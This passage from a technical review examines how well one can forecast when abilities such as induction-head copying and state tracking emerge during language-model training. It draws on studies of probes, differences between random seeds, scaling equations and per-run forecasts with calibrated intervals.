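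Barak and colleagues call ρ a *progress measure*, an idea that later work applied to grokking. Under their definition, a progress measure only has to carry some information about the time left. They point out that this allows trivial examples, such as the step count of a program that checks every possible set in a fixed order. The weight measure also has no natural threshold for a warning, because weights move even when a network trains on noise. A forecaster would need earlier runs with the same learning rate to know how much movement is unusual.

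Training can also build a feature at one position because it helps at another. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) separates the gradient behind a feature into three parts. One comes from predicting the next token, one from later positions that attend to this one, and one from other positions that share the same weights. When the second part was blocked, models could not learn at all on a small task that needs two attention layers working together.

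Researchers also studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, where the board is a state that changes with every move. Training pushed the model more strongly to represent squares that affected the next legal moves than to represent other squares. A probe for the whole state may therefore score poorly even when the model already represents the parts it needs at that moment.

### Quiet features as leading indicators

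Naidu and colleagues plotted quiet features against training steps in six panels covering four of the tasks, and in each panel the feature became readable before the loss began to fall. They did not report lead times. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, and the paper gives no rule for when a probe counts as successful, so anyone estimating a lead time from the plots would have to choose a threshold after seeing the outcome. The plots also mark only the start of the fall in loss. A model would pass a test requiring, say, 95% accuracy later than that, so the lead time for such a test would be longer.

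Most of the evidence compares separate models trained with different budgets. Each run lowered its learning rate on a schedule fitted to its own length, so a model from a short run differs from a checkpoint partway through a long one. Some features appear early both in plots that compare separate models and in plots that follow a single run, but only the single-run plots can show how long before the loss falls those features appear.

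Naidu and colleagues also chose the single runs because they succeeded. For each task, they plotted the best run at the smallest budget at which a model reached 100% accuracy, so these runs can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. The comparison across budgets suggests that false alarms could be a problem, since the carry is readable below the critical budget, in models that finished training without solving addition. An alarm based on the carry would have gone off in those runs too, but they are best treated as censored, because models of the same size succeeded with larger budgets.

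There is also no comparison across seeds. The carry would help predict when a model will learn addition only if, within one configuration, it appeared earlier in the runs that learn addition earlier. It could instead appear at about the same step in every run, with the delay between the carry and addition varying at random. The carry would then always come first but would not help predict which runs will learn early.

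Training a probe also requires researchers to choose the intermediate result in advance and label it for thousands of examples. The labels are easy to compute for addition, and so are the parity and coset labels for permutations. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports similar probes, trained at each layer and training step, for the hidden variables of an artificial grammar, which the experimenters also knew. In ordinary text the right target is often unclear, as it was in the boxes task, and a probe may fail only because the model is using a different algorithm.

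Some signals avoid this problem because they aren't specific to the task. Gopalani and Hu found that the activations at different output positions became nearly parallel early in training, then spread apart as the model improved. But in OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity between these activations fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. A signal that has mostly finished changing by then is unlikely to predict when a much later ability will appear.

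The probe loss for many quiet features was U-shaped across budgets. It fell before the drop in task loss and rose again afterwards, though it stayed below the level for random networks. Naidu and colleagues suggest that models with larger budgets switch to another way of representing the same information. An alarm should therefore record the first time the probe loss falls below its threshold and ignore later crossings back above it. The same probe loss can occur on the way down, before the model can add, and on the way up, after it has learned, so with only one checkpoint, one would also need the task loss to tell which. A straight line fitted to the falling part would also give wrong predictions, since the probe loss may turn upward long before it reaches zero.

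## Attention patterns and random seeds: why the time varies between runs

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues explain why runs with the same configuration learn a skill at different times, or not at all. A model gains the skill when a few heads begin to attend to the right tokens, and when this happens depends on the seed. The skills they studied don't require deep state tracking. But a transformer that merges spans of updates also has to learn which earlier positions to read, so the same explanation might apply.

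### Ten seeds of the same model

Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. In the main test, a model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which it must predict. A run passes at the first checkpoint where the correct number is the model's top prediction. All ten seeds passed by the end of training at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The runs that passed did so at widely different steps. Larger models passed earlier on average. However, runs that never pass have no passing time to include, so averaging the rest makes small models look faster than they are.

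The change is also sudden on a continuous measure. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the team's blog post about the work, describes one run of a 410-million-parameter model in which the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6.

However, the event is narrow because it depends on a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues compared several copying prompts, they kept only the models that solved all of them, and seven of the ten 410-million-parameter models qualified.

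It is also unclear which part of the seed matters. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 of these 50 runs in *PolyPythias*, and their seeds set both the initial weights and how the training text was shuffled and packed into sequences. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences to the initial weights, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data order. In the permutation models of Li and colleagues, data order alone changed which algorithm a model learned.

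### Giving an earlier model later attention patterns

To find what changed during the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. They ran the earlier model on the prompt but replaced one head's attention pattern with that of the same head in the later model. Everything else stayed the same, including the information the head collects from each position. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the correct token rose.

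According to the blog post, patching just two heads recovered most of the gain. One attends to the previous token, and the other finds the token to copy. The earlier model could therefore already use the right attention pattern but had not yet learned it.

This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but it is little help in forecasting because the patch comes from a later checkpoint. The test also doesn't show why the heads changed when they did, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the attention changed before the probability rose or at the same time.

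### Two tasks with a known attention pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on two artificial tasks in which a rule turns one state into the next.

In the *linear map* task, the state is a row of *S* bits, and each bit of the new state is the parity of *s* bits of the old one. If the first new bit depends on old bits 2, 5 and 9, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the new bit is 0. In matrix form,

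new state = *A* × old state (mod 2),

where each row of *A* contains *s* ones and the rest are zeros. *A* stays the same throughout a run. The model must therefore learn, for each new bit, which old bits count. This is the sparse parity problem of the previous section, repeated *S* times.

In the *cellular automaton* task, the state is a row of *S* cells, usually in four colours. A lookup table determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In the main experiments, each sequence shows 16 successive states produced by one of 256 tables, and the model must infer which table applies. The correct attention pattern is simply to attend to three neighbouring cells in the previous state.

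| Task | State size | Result within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 8 | learned for every *s* |
| Linear map | 16 | learned at *s* = 3, almost no progress at *s* = 8 |
| Linear map | 32 | rarely learned unless *s* is 1 or 32 |
| Cellular automaton | 4 to 256 | the plateau grows by a roughly constant factor with each doubling |
| Cellular automaton | 512 | no progress |

The plateaus almost disappeared when Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. The linear map with 16 bits and *s* = 8 then took fewer than 1,000 steps to learn. On the cellular automaton, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every state size. These results agree with Gopalani and Hu's experiments on sums of neighbouring numbers.

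Both tasks involve updating a state, but the main experiments only test one update at a time (depth 1). The linear map has a single update, and in the cellular automaton the model can always read the previous state. In further runs, the rule was applied several times between the states shown, so the model had to compose several updates. This generally did not change the length of the plateau. But the plateau counted as over once the loss fell below 1.3, which is only slightly below the loss from guessing among four colours (ln 4 ≈ 1.39). The result therefore covers only the first small improvement, and exact tracking at greater depth could still take much longer to learn.

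### Learning as a search by many heads

On the linear map, the loss drops suddenly each time the model learns a row of *A*. Different seeds learn the rows in different orders and at different times. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares this to a lottery in which each head is a ticket that might produce the right pattern, so a model with more heads should find it sooner. Adding heads did lower the final loss on both tasks, which supports this. The linear map was also hardest when *s* was about half of *S*, where the number of possible sets of bits is largest. With 16 bits, there are 560 possible sets of three and 12,870 of eight.

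If the search were purely random, it would be nearly impossible to forecast. Suppose each of *m* heads has the same small probability *q* of finding the pattern at every step, independently of the others. The probability that none has found it after *t* steps is then

(1 − *q*)<sup>*mt*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*qmt*</sup>.

The average wait and its standard deviation are both 1/(*qm*) steps. Doubling the number of heads would halve both, which fits the finding that larger models learn earlier and more reliably. But a 90% interval for the emergence time would run from 0.05 to 3 times the average. A run that had already waited 50,000 steps would be no closer to success than a new one, and nothing in its log could give advance warning.

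Several findings count against this extreme version. Barak and colleagues' networks never learned sparse parity near the start of training. The number of possible sets also can't be the whole explanation. There are fewer ways to choose two bits out of 32 (496) than three out of 16 (560), yet Baherwani and colleagues report that models rarely learned the 32-bit task with *s* = 2. Models with 8 or 12 layers also failed to learn the linear map in 10,000 steps, although they had many more heads than the one-layer models that succeeded. According to the blog post, emergence does not come down to a coin flip at each step.

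A more plausible account is that the seed gives some attention heads an initial advantage, and training then strengthens them gradually. If so, measuring the heads could help predict when a run will succeed. The distribution of emergence times would help decide between the two accounts, but ten seeds per model size are too few to show its shape clearly.

### Does attention change before the loss?

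*Attention entropy*, one possible leading indicator, measures how widely a head spreads its attention. If the head gives position *j* a share *p*<sub>j</sub> of its attention, the entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> log *p*<sub>j</sub>. Attention spread evenly over 16 positions has an entropy of ln 16 ≈ 2.77, compared with ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three positions.

In the linear map run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the entropy of two attention heads fell during the same window of training as the loss on one output bit dropped to zero. On this evidence, entropy shows when learning is happening but doesn't forecast it. Gopalani and Hu, by contrast, found that the share of attention on the correct positions rose while the loss was still flat.

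The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Suppose a head starts with even attention over 16 positions, three of them correct, and the share on those three doubles from 19% to 38%. Its entropy falls only from 2.77 to 2.68. Baherwani and colleagues also summed the entropy over all 16 output bits, so a change that affected only one bit would be even harder to see. Entropy can also miss a shift in attention from one position to another. In another of their tests, where a Pythia model had to name the right person in a sentence, one head moved its attention from "John" to "Mary". The two experiments also differed in task and architecture, so the measure may not be the only reason.

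Logging attention on the correct positions therefore looks more promising than logging entropy, but it requires knowing those positions in advance. For the associative algorithm, we know them from theory. No one has yet shown that attention to these positions rises before a model can track permutations.

Gopalani and Hu tested one simple form of state tracking, a running total modulo 17. But their model had access to its previous answer, and its final attention pattern focused on that answer and the next number, so it needed to apply only one update at a time.

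### Success and failure as two clusters

With more seeds, runs often separate into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the scores were *bimodal*, with one cluster of runs doing well and another doing badly.

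Variation between seeds can make progress across model sizes look more sudden than it is. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where the cluster of successful runs first appeared. Someone who trained one model of each size could see a jump at almost any point after that, depending on the seeds.

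The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also appeared in a grammar test where models turned statements into questions. Most of the 80 six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, but some scored 0% because they had learned a rule based on word order.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a pretrained model, then retrained it with 80 seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. Across the seeds, the losses on the questions fell into clusters, while the training losses formed a single smooth peak. Overall training loss may therefore be a poor indicator of which runs have learned a particular skill.

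All of these scores come from the end of training, and final scores alone can't show why the runs form two clusters. Every run may eventually make a sudden jump, but at a different time, so stopping them all at the same step leaves some before the jump and others after it. In that case, the failed runs are just late, and a forecaster should treat them as censored. In the grammar test, however, the failed runs had settled on a competing rule, so more training might not have helped.

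### Stable averages and unusual runs

Scores on broad benchmarks vary much less between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size usually followed similar accuracy curves. They also report that general language skills began to develop around step 1,000 across sizes and seeds, roughly when induction heads form.

Models with similar scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. The time at which a model learns to answer a particular prompt could therefore vary widely between seeds even when benchmark averages are stable.

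Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden increases in loss and ended with unusually low scores. To look for early signs, van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. Both runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. Even so, *PolyPythias* reports that reliably predicting the final score took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

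A signal of general trouble in training may also be a poor predictor of a specific skill. If both papers number the seeds in the same way, seed 4 is one of the seven models that solved all of Baherwani and colleagues' copying prompts, while seeds 2 and 8, which trained normally, are not.

### Five parity runs and their mean

Li and Lu (2026), in *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, show how misleading an average over seeds can be. They trained a small recurrent model, which stores its state as angles on a circle, to report the running parity of 16 bits. They then tested it on sequences of 64 bits. Its accuracy over all positions was:

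| Seed | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.731 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.782 |

No run scored close to the mean of 0.782. Four were between 4 and 7 percentage points below it, and the fifth was 22 points above. The range within one standard deviation (0.11) of the mean, from 0.67 to 0.89, includes all four failures and excludes the only success. The failures also differ in kind from the success, which the mean doesn't show. A model would score 0.73 by tracking the first 29 bits perfectly and guessing the rest, whereas the successful run, seed 44, made essentially no mistakes.

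All five models scored perfectly on 16-bit sequences, so the scores measure how far each model's ability extended rather than when it emerged. The results also call for some caution because the paper gives two different averages for this model on 32-bit sequences, 0.922 in the main results and 0.970 in the appendix.

The average describes a typical run well for other architectures in the same experiment, though only the individual results can show this. All five ordinary recurrent networks scored 1.000 on 64 bits, and the five transformers scored between 0.59 and 0.62.

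A forecast of emergence time for a configuration with two clusters needs both the probability that a run will succeed and an interval for the emergence time if it does. Five seeds are too few to estimate even the probability of success. With one success in five, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends from about 0.5% to 72%.

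## What can be predicted before a run starts

The run's configuration is known before training starts, so measurements made during the run help forecast a capability only if they improve on a prediction from the configuration alone. Researchers have an equation that predicts the training step at which induction heads form. For state tracking, they have estimates of how much data a model needs and a theory of how a simplified transformer learns to track state by writing each state down.

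### An equation for induction heads

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size *B* (sequences per step) and the context length *C* (tokens per sequence). They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

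To detect induction heads, they showed each model a random string of tokens twice. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that came next in the first copy, so they measured how much attention each head gave to that token. The best head's score stays low, climbs, then levels off. They fitted three straight lines to this curve and took the first bend as the emergence time. Over 35 models, the best fit was

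steps = e<sup>13.26</sup> / (*B*<sup>0.369</sup> × *C*<sup>0.616</sup>).

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, this is about 574,000 / (2.78 × 71.5), or 2,900 steps. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23%, and doubling the context length cuts it by 35%. Either change increases the total number of tokens processed by then, because each step contains twice as many tokens and the number of steps falls by less than half.

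The predicted and observed times correlate at *r* = 0.986, but this overstates how well the equation predicts. Aoyama and colleagues calculated the correlation with times in tokens, so both times include the number of tokens per step, which differs by a factor of about 4,000 between runs. A stricter test was to fit the equation to 28 of the models and predict the number of steps for the other seven. Over five splits, the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

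Model size did not improve the prediction. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125, so a model ten times larger might form induction heads about 30% earlier or later. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to copy strings of numbers earlier. Both results could be true if the heads start to form at the same step in all the models, but larger models then need less training to pass a copying test.

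The choice of event can greatly change the predicted time. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to copying accuracy, the exponents were larger, and the predicted time for the example above was about 9,200 steps instead of 2,900. For Pythia, which has a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, the two equations nearly agree, at about 450 and 410 steps.

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with two more seeds. They report the averages as logarithms, apparently to base 10, which convert to these numbers of steps:

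| Batch size | Context length | Equation | Average of three seeds | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,000 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 800 | 810 | 8% |

Seeds of the same configuration differ little, while the equation misses by 20% or more in three of the six configurations. Running a configuration once would therefore often predict its next seed better than the equation does. However, the spread between seeds is uncertain because it comes from three runs and widely spaced checkpoints. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the nearest checkpoints were 610 steps apart, so the standard deviation of about 220 steps depends on the lines fitted between checkpoints.

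### Repeated word pairs

Induction heads are useful only if the text repeats itself, so Aoyama and colleagues also varied how often it does. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. *Reliability* is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

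They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. Whether induction heads formed depended on a boundary close to

reliability = 0.156 × frequency<sup>−0.378</sup>.

For the heads to form, about 37% of repeats must be reliable if one token in ten is a repeat, and 89% if only one in 100 is. In natural text, changing the share of passages with repeated pairs affected how steeply the attention score rose, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. So the amount of text per step mainly determines when the heads form, while the content of the text can determine whether they form at all.

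No one appears to have fitted an equation of this kind to state tracking, and the exponent for context length might change sign. In a word problem, a longer sequence gives the model more states to learn from at each training step, but it also makes the problem deeper. Aoyama and colleagues mention a similar conflict in a task where models look up stored pairs. Longer contexts delayed learning in that task, probably because the right item was harder to find.

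### How much data state tracking needs

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured the smallest training set from which a model can learn to track state. Their main task was adding numbers modulo *m*, so the state has *m* possible values. They compared a six-layer transformer with recurrent networks that had a single layer, using three formats:

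- *Final answer only.* The model reads the whole sequence and gives the total.
- *A state after every update.* The model gives the running total at each number, as in the permutation experiments of Li and colleagues.
- *Written steps.* The model reads the whole sequence, then writes out the running totals one by one and can read back what it has written.

For each combination, they searched for the smallest number of sequences that brought the loss on new sequences below 0.0001. The search took more than 200,000 training runs. These are the results when models gave a state after every update and the sequences had mixed lengths:

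| Number of states | Maximum length | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 27 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 313 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 11,700 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 671 | 153 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 million | 80 |
| 5 | 30 | not learned | 47 |
| 20 | 5 | 4,500 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 190,900 | 934 |
| 20 | 20 | not learned | 870 |

Both models need more data as the number of states grows. With longer sequences, the transformer needs far more data, while the LSTM needs less because it applies the same update at every position, so a longer sequence trains that update more times. When the models were trained on only the final answer, the transformer learned parity up to length 10 and a few cases with three or five states at length 5, but nothing harder.

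These figures can give a rough lower limit on emergence time. Ebrahimi and colleagues used batches of 64, so a run that sees each sequence once needs 31,250 steps to see 2 million of them. It might need many more, because their models could go through the same data repeatedly for up to 250,000 steps. They also counted a training set as large enough if the best of 15 runs (three learning rates with five seeds each) succeeded, so the result doesn't show how much data a typical run needs.

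Ebrahimi and colleagues then asked whether learning one length helps with another. They added up the data that separate models needed to learn each length and divided the total by the data that one model needed to learn all the lengths together:

κ = (Σ<sub>n=2…L</sub> N<sub>n</sub>) / N<sub>joint</sub>

A κ well above 1 means that what the model learns at one length helps it at others. If κ is near 1, training a single model for all lengths saves nothing, and if it is below 1, learning one length interferes with learning others. For addition modulo 5 with up to ten numbers, κ was well above 1 for recurrent networks, except with written steps. For transformers, it was about 1 or lower in every format, and only 0.28 with written steps. The same pattern appeared on S<sub>5</sub>.

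A transformer's progress on short sequences may not predict its progress on long ones. But the evidence for this is weaker for models that give a state after every update, because a sequence of ten updates already contains all the shorter problems.

### Why writing down the states helps

In the shell game, someone who notes the pea's position after each swap can work out the next position from the last note and the next swap, without combining swaps. A transformer that writes out its states can do the same, so a problem of depth 10 becomes ten problems of depth 1, each of which a fixed number of layers can solve. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that, under standard conjectures, this takes transformers past their usual limit, because writing a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough to solve the word problem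 on S<sub>5</sub>.

Writing out the steps can greatly reduce the data a model needs. With five states and sequences of up to 20 numbers, Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer needed 1,700 sequences when it wrote them out and 2 million when it had to give each state in a single pass.

Even when the model writes out the steps, it still has to find the right update for each one. If all sequences have ten updates, the right one is always the same distance back, but that distance changes with the length of the sequence. This may explain why the transformer needed only 30 sequences when they all had ten numbers, but 1,100 when the lengths varied from two to ten. It may also explain why κ was so low.

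The states also have to appear often enough. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutation problems into records of a programming session in which print commands reveal parts of the state. Linear recurrent networks capable of state tracking did well, but transformers still failed, probably because a model has to combine all the updates between one print command and the next.

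### A transformer whose learning can be calculated

*Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for how a simplified transformer learns to write out states. The model follows one object among *N* = 32 positions. It reads *L* = 10 updates, each drawn from a set of *d* = 32 permutations, and the object's starting position. It then writes the position after each update.

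The model has two parts that learn. An attention head has to find the next update, which is always ten tokens back. A logic module holds one table for each permutation and has to learn where that permutation sends each position. Three numbers describe their progress:

- *A* is the share of attention on the correct update. It starts at 1/*L*, or 0.1.
- *R* measures how well each table matches its own permutation. It starts at 0.
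- *S* measures how well the tables match the other permutations. It also starts at 0.

If η is the learning rate and ε is the probability that an average prediction still gives to wrong answers, the equations are

d*A*/dα = ηε × *cL* × *A*(1 − *A*)(*R* − *S*)

d*R*/dα = ηε × (*A* + (1 − *A*)/*d*)

d*S*/dα = ηε × (1 − *A*)/*d*

Here α is the number of training steps divided by *dN*, and *c* is a constant that depends on the sizes above, the starting weights and how the model encodes positions.

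At first, the head spreads its attention over all ten updates, so the logic module can't identify which one moved the object. Each table therefore learns a mixture of all 32 permutations, in which its own permutation has the largest weight, but only about 13%. Attention barely changes during this phase because the rate of change depends on *R* − *S*, which starts at zero. Attending to the right update has no benefit until its table differs from the others.

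As that difference grows, attention shifts to the right update. This makes the tables learn faster, which strengthens attention further. By the time *A* reaches 1, *S* has stopped growing and, for the same error, *R* grows almost eight times as fast as it did at the start. Learning then slows as ε approaches zero.

The equations also show what sets the length of the wait. Subtracting the third from the second gives the growth of *R* − *S*, and dividing the first equation by the result removes both the learning rate and the error:

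1 − *A* = (1 − 1/*L*) × exp(−*cL*(*R* − *S*)²/2)

Since *c* is roughly proportional to *dN*/*L*², the number of steps before attention takes off is roughly proportional to *L*√(*dN*)/η. Doubling the number of updates, *L*, would roughly double the wait, and doubling the learning rate, η, would halve it. These proportions are derived from the equations rather than measured, but the equations closely match the averages of *A*, *R* and *S* over 100 seeds.

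Final accuracy changes much more suddenly than any of these quantities. If the model gets each step right with probability ρ, its chance of getting the tenth position right is about

(31/32) × ((32ρ − 1)/31)<sup>10</sup> + 1/32.

| Accuracy on one step | Accuracy after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% |

This formula resembles the earlier example of errors that compound over 20 updates, but independence is easier to justify here because each step starts from a written state. Forner and colleagues predicted the right shape, but their predicted rise comes slightly too early.

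Writing out the states therefore changes when state tracking emerges, as well as how much data the model needs. The model has to learn only one shallow skill, updating the state by one step, and once it has, accuracy at different depths rises almost together. Reaching 95% accuracy requires a one-step accuracy of 99.0% at the fifth position and 99.5% at the tenth. When transformers track permutations in a single pass, deeper tracking can emerge much later or never.

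Other transformers may not learn in the same order. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), a shallow transformer could learn its attention pattern in a single step if its output layer was already partly trained. This agrees with Forner and colleagues' equations, in which attention would learn quickly if the tables were correct at the start. Gopalani and Hu's experiments suggest otherwise, because a trained feedforward network did not remove the plateau. Forner and colleagues' model also has fixed embeddings and a specially built logic module, so the order could be different in a standard transformer.

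### Fine-tuning smaller models

An earlier method uses small models to predict what larger ones will do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started with models that performed no better than chance on a task and trained them further on examples of it. This *fine-tuning* made the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples moved the threshold further. They described the threshold, measured as a pre-training loss *E*, by

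*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)<sup>*a*</sup> + *C*,

where *D* is the number of examples and *k*, *a* and *C* are constants to fit. To predict when a model would manage without fine-tuning, they reduced *D* to the handful of examples in a prompt.

Using checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted the threshold on four benchmarks to within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). They could do this with 1.9 to 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model had used. But 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for a difficult coding benchmark, they placed the threshold 0.15 nats beyond Llama 2 70B, which they estimated would require a model with about 325 billion parameters.

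More recent work has moved toward predictions within a run. In 2026, for example, Liu, Sun and colleagues estimated learning curves from function vectors. Snell and colleagues' method also has a weakness in deep state tracking, because fine-tuning a small model with too few layers to compose 50 updates cannot show when a model with more layers would learn to do it.

### What the configuration leaves open

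An equation that uses only batch size and context length predicts the same emergence time for every seed of a configuration. Its predictions can therefore correlate almost perfectly with the observed times across many configurations, but it cannot predict which of two runs that differ only in seed will learn first. Forner and colleagues note that the starting weights change how each run learns, but their theory has the same limit because its main equations describe an average.

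If a test mixes runs with different batch sizes, a logged signal that only reflects batch size will appear to predict emergence. To show that the signal adds information beyond the configuration, one has to compare runs that differ only in seed, as Howe did for induction heads.

The room for better forecasts depends on the capability. For induction heads with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, someone who had seen the three seeds could predict about 3,200 steps for the next one and expect a typical error of a few hundred. State tracking seems to leave more room for improvement. Zhang and Li's three transformers that learned D<sub>4</sub> from two kinds of update had the same configuration, but they reached exact tracking at between 25,000 and 45,000 steps.

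## Induction heads: forecasts scored run by run

Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, to look for differences in timing that the configuration can't explain. For each run, Howe forecast when the model would learn to copy a repeated passage. The median forecast was made 975 steps in advance, and all 30 models learned to copy within 150 steps of the predicted time. The method worked less well when Howe changed the kind of language or the learning rate, and the version that still works after those changes gives much vaguer predictions.

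Induction appears to be the only language-model capability for which anyone has scored forecasts run by run, so it is the best available guide to how well state tracking might be forecast. But copying a repeated passage is not deep state tracking, because it takes the same two lookups regardless of the passage's length.

### How a model continues a repeated sequence

If a model reads A B C A B and the sequence is repeating, the next token is C. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced the ability to make this prediction to attention heads in two different layers.

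| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Preceding token, recorded in the first layer | | A | B | C | A |

A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and records which token is there. Position 3 then contains C and the information that B came before it. In the second layer, an *induction head* at position 5, where the current token is B, attends to position 3 because the previous token recorded there is also B. The head then raises the probability of C, and it can do this even when the tokens are random.

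The second lookup depends on the first, so the previous-token head is a precursor in the strict sense of being a component of the mechanism. This dependence also explains why copying normally takes at least two layers, though Aoyama and colleagues note that a single layer can be enough if the vector at each position is exponentially wider.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes how the ability develops. At early checkpoints, the models of Olsson and colleagues predicted tokens from their overall frequency and gained nothing from having seen A B before. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the models began to predict C. The training loss showed only a small bump.

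Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the previous-token step affects the timing. They built its contribution into the attention calculation, so a model no longer needed a separate head in an earlier layer to supply it. One-layer models then learned to use the context in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models made the transition earlier.

### Thirty runs that differ only in seed

Howe used an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it, except that some passages repeat within a sequence. The distance between the two copies varies. In a trial run, Howe found that models could succeed on an early version of the design by using a shortcut based on position.

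The 30 main runs were two-layer transformers with the same configuration. Another 15 runs served as negatives. Ten used the same language without repetition, so training never rewarded copying, and five had only one layer.

The forecast event was a *copy advantage* of at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. Copy advantage measures how much better a model predicts the repeated part of a random sequence. At 2 nats, the correct tokens are typically about seven times as probable as they would be without the repetition. The alarm went off when any head in the first layer had a previous-token score of 0.10 or more, meaning it gave roughly a tenth or more of its attention to the preceding token.

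The runs passed the test between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The slowest therefore took 1.31 times as long as the fastest, just above the ratio of 1.3 that Howe had set beforehand as the minimum for a worthwhile test. The order of the alarms closely matched the order of the events:

| Signal | Rank correlation with emergence time | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
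| Training loss falls below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

With 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is 0.911 to 0.995. Lead times for the previous-token score ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps, or about 15% of the time to emergence. Howe chose the best loss threshold after seeing the results, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still gave almost no warning. In at least one run, the loss crossed the threshold 25 steps after emergence. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone and reports this as a mistake.

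Copy advantage rose gradually before it jumped, but the timing of this early rise did not predict the time of the event across runs (rank correlation −0.03). A smooth measure of behaviour can therefore improve before a capability appears without showing which runs will acquire it first.

None of the 15 negative runs raised an alarm. In the runs without repetition, the highest previous-token score stayed between 0.036 and 0.061. This surprised Howe, who had expected previous-token heads to form anyway and cause false alarms. They probably didn't form because a model can predict this language from the current token alone. Attending to the previous token is useful only when passages repeat.

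### From an alarm to an interval

To turn each alarm into an interval, Howe used *split-conformal calibration*, which sets the width from the errors of earlier forecasts:

1. Forecast that the event will come 975 steps after the alarm.
2. Apply this forecast to a set of calibration runs and record how far off it was in each. Howe used seeds 1 to 15.
3. Sort the errors. For 90% coverage with *n* calibration runs, choose the error at rank ⌈0.9(*n* + 1)⌉. With 15 runs this is rank 15, the largest error.
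4. Extend the forecast for each new run by that amount in both directions.

The method assumes that a new run comes from the same process as the calibration runs, so its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 16 errors. The probability that its error is the largest is 1/16, so the interval should contain the event at least 15/16 of the time, or about 94%, whatever the distribution of the errors. A change of configuration breaks the assumption.

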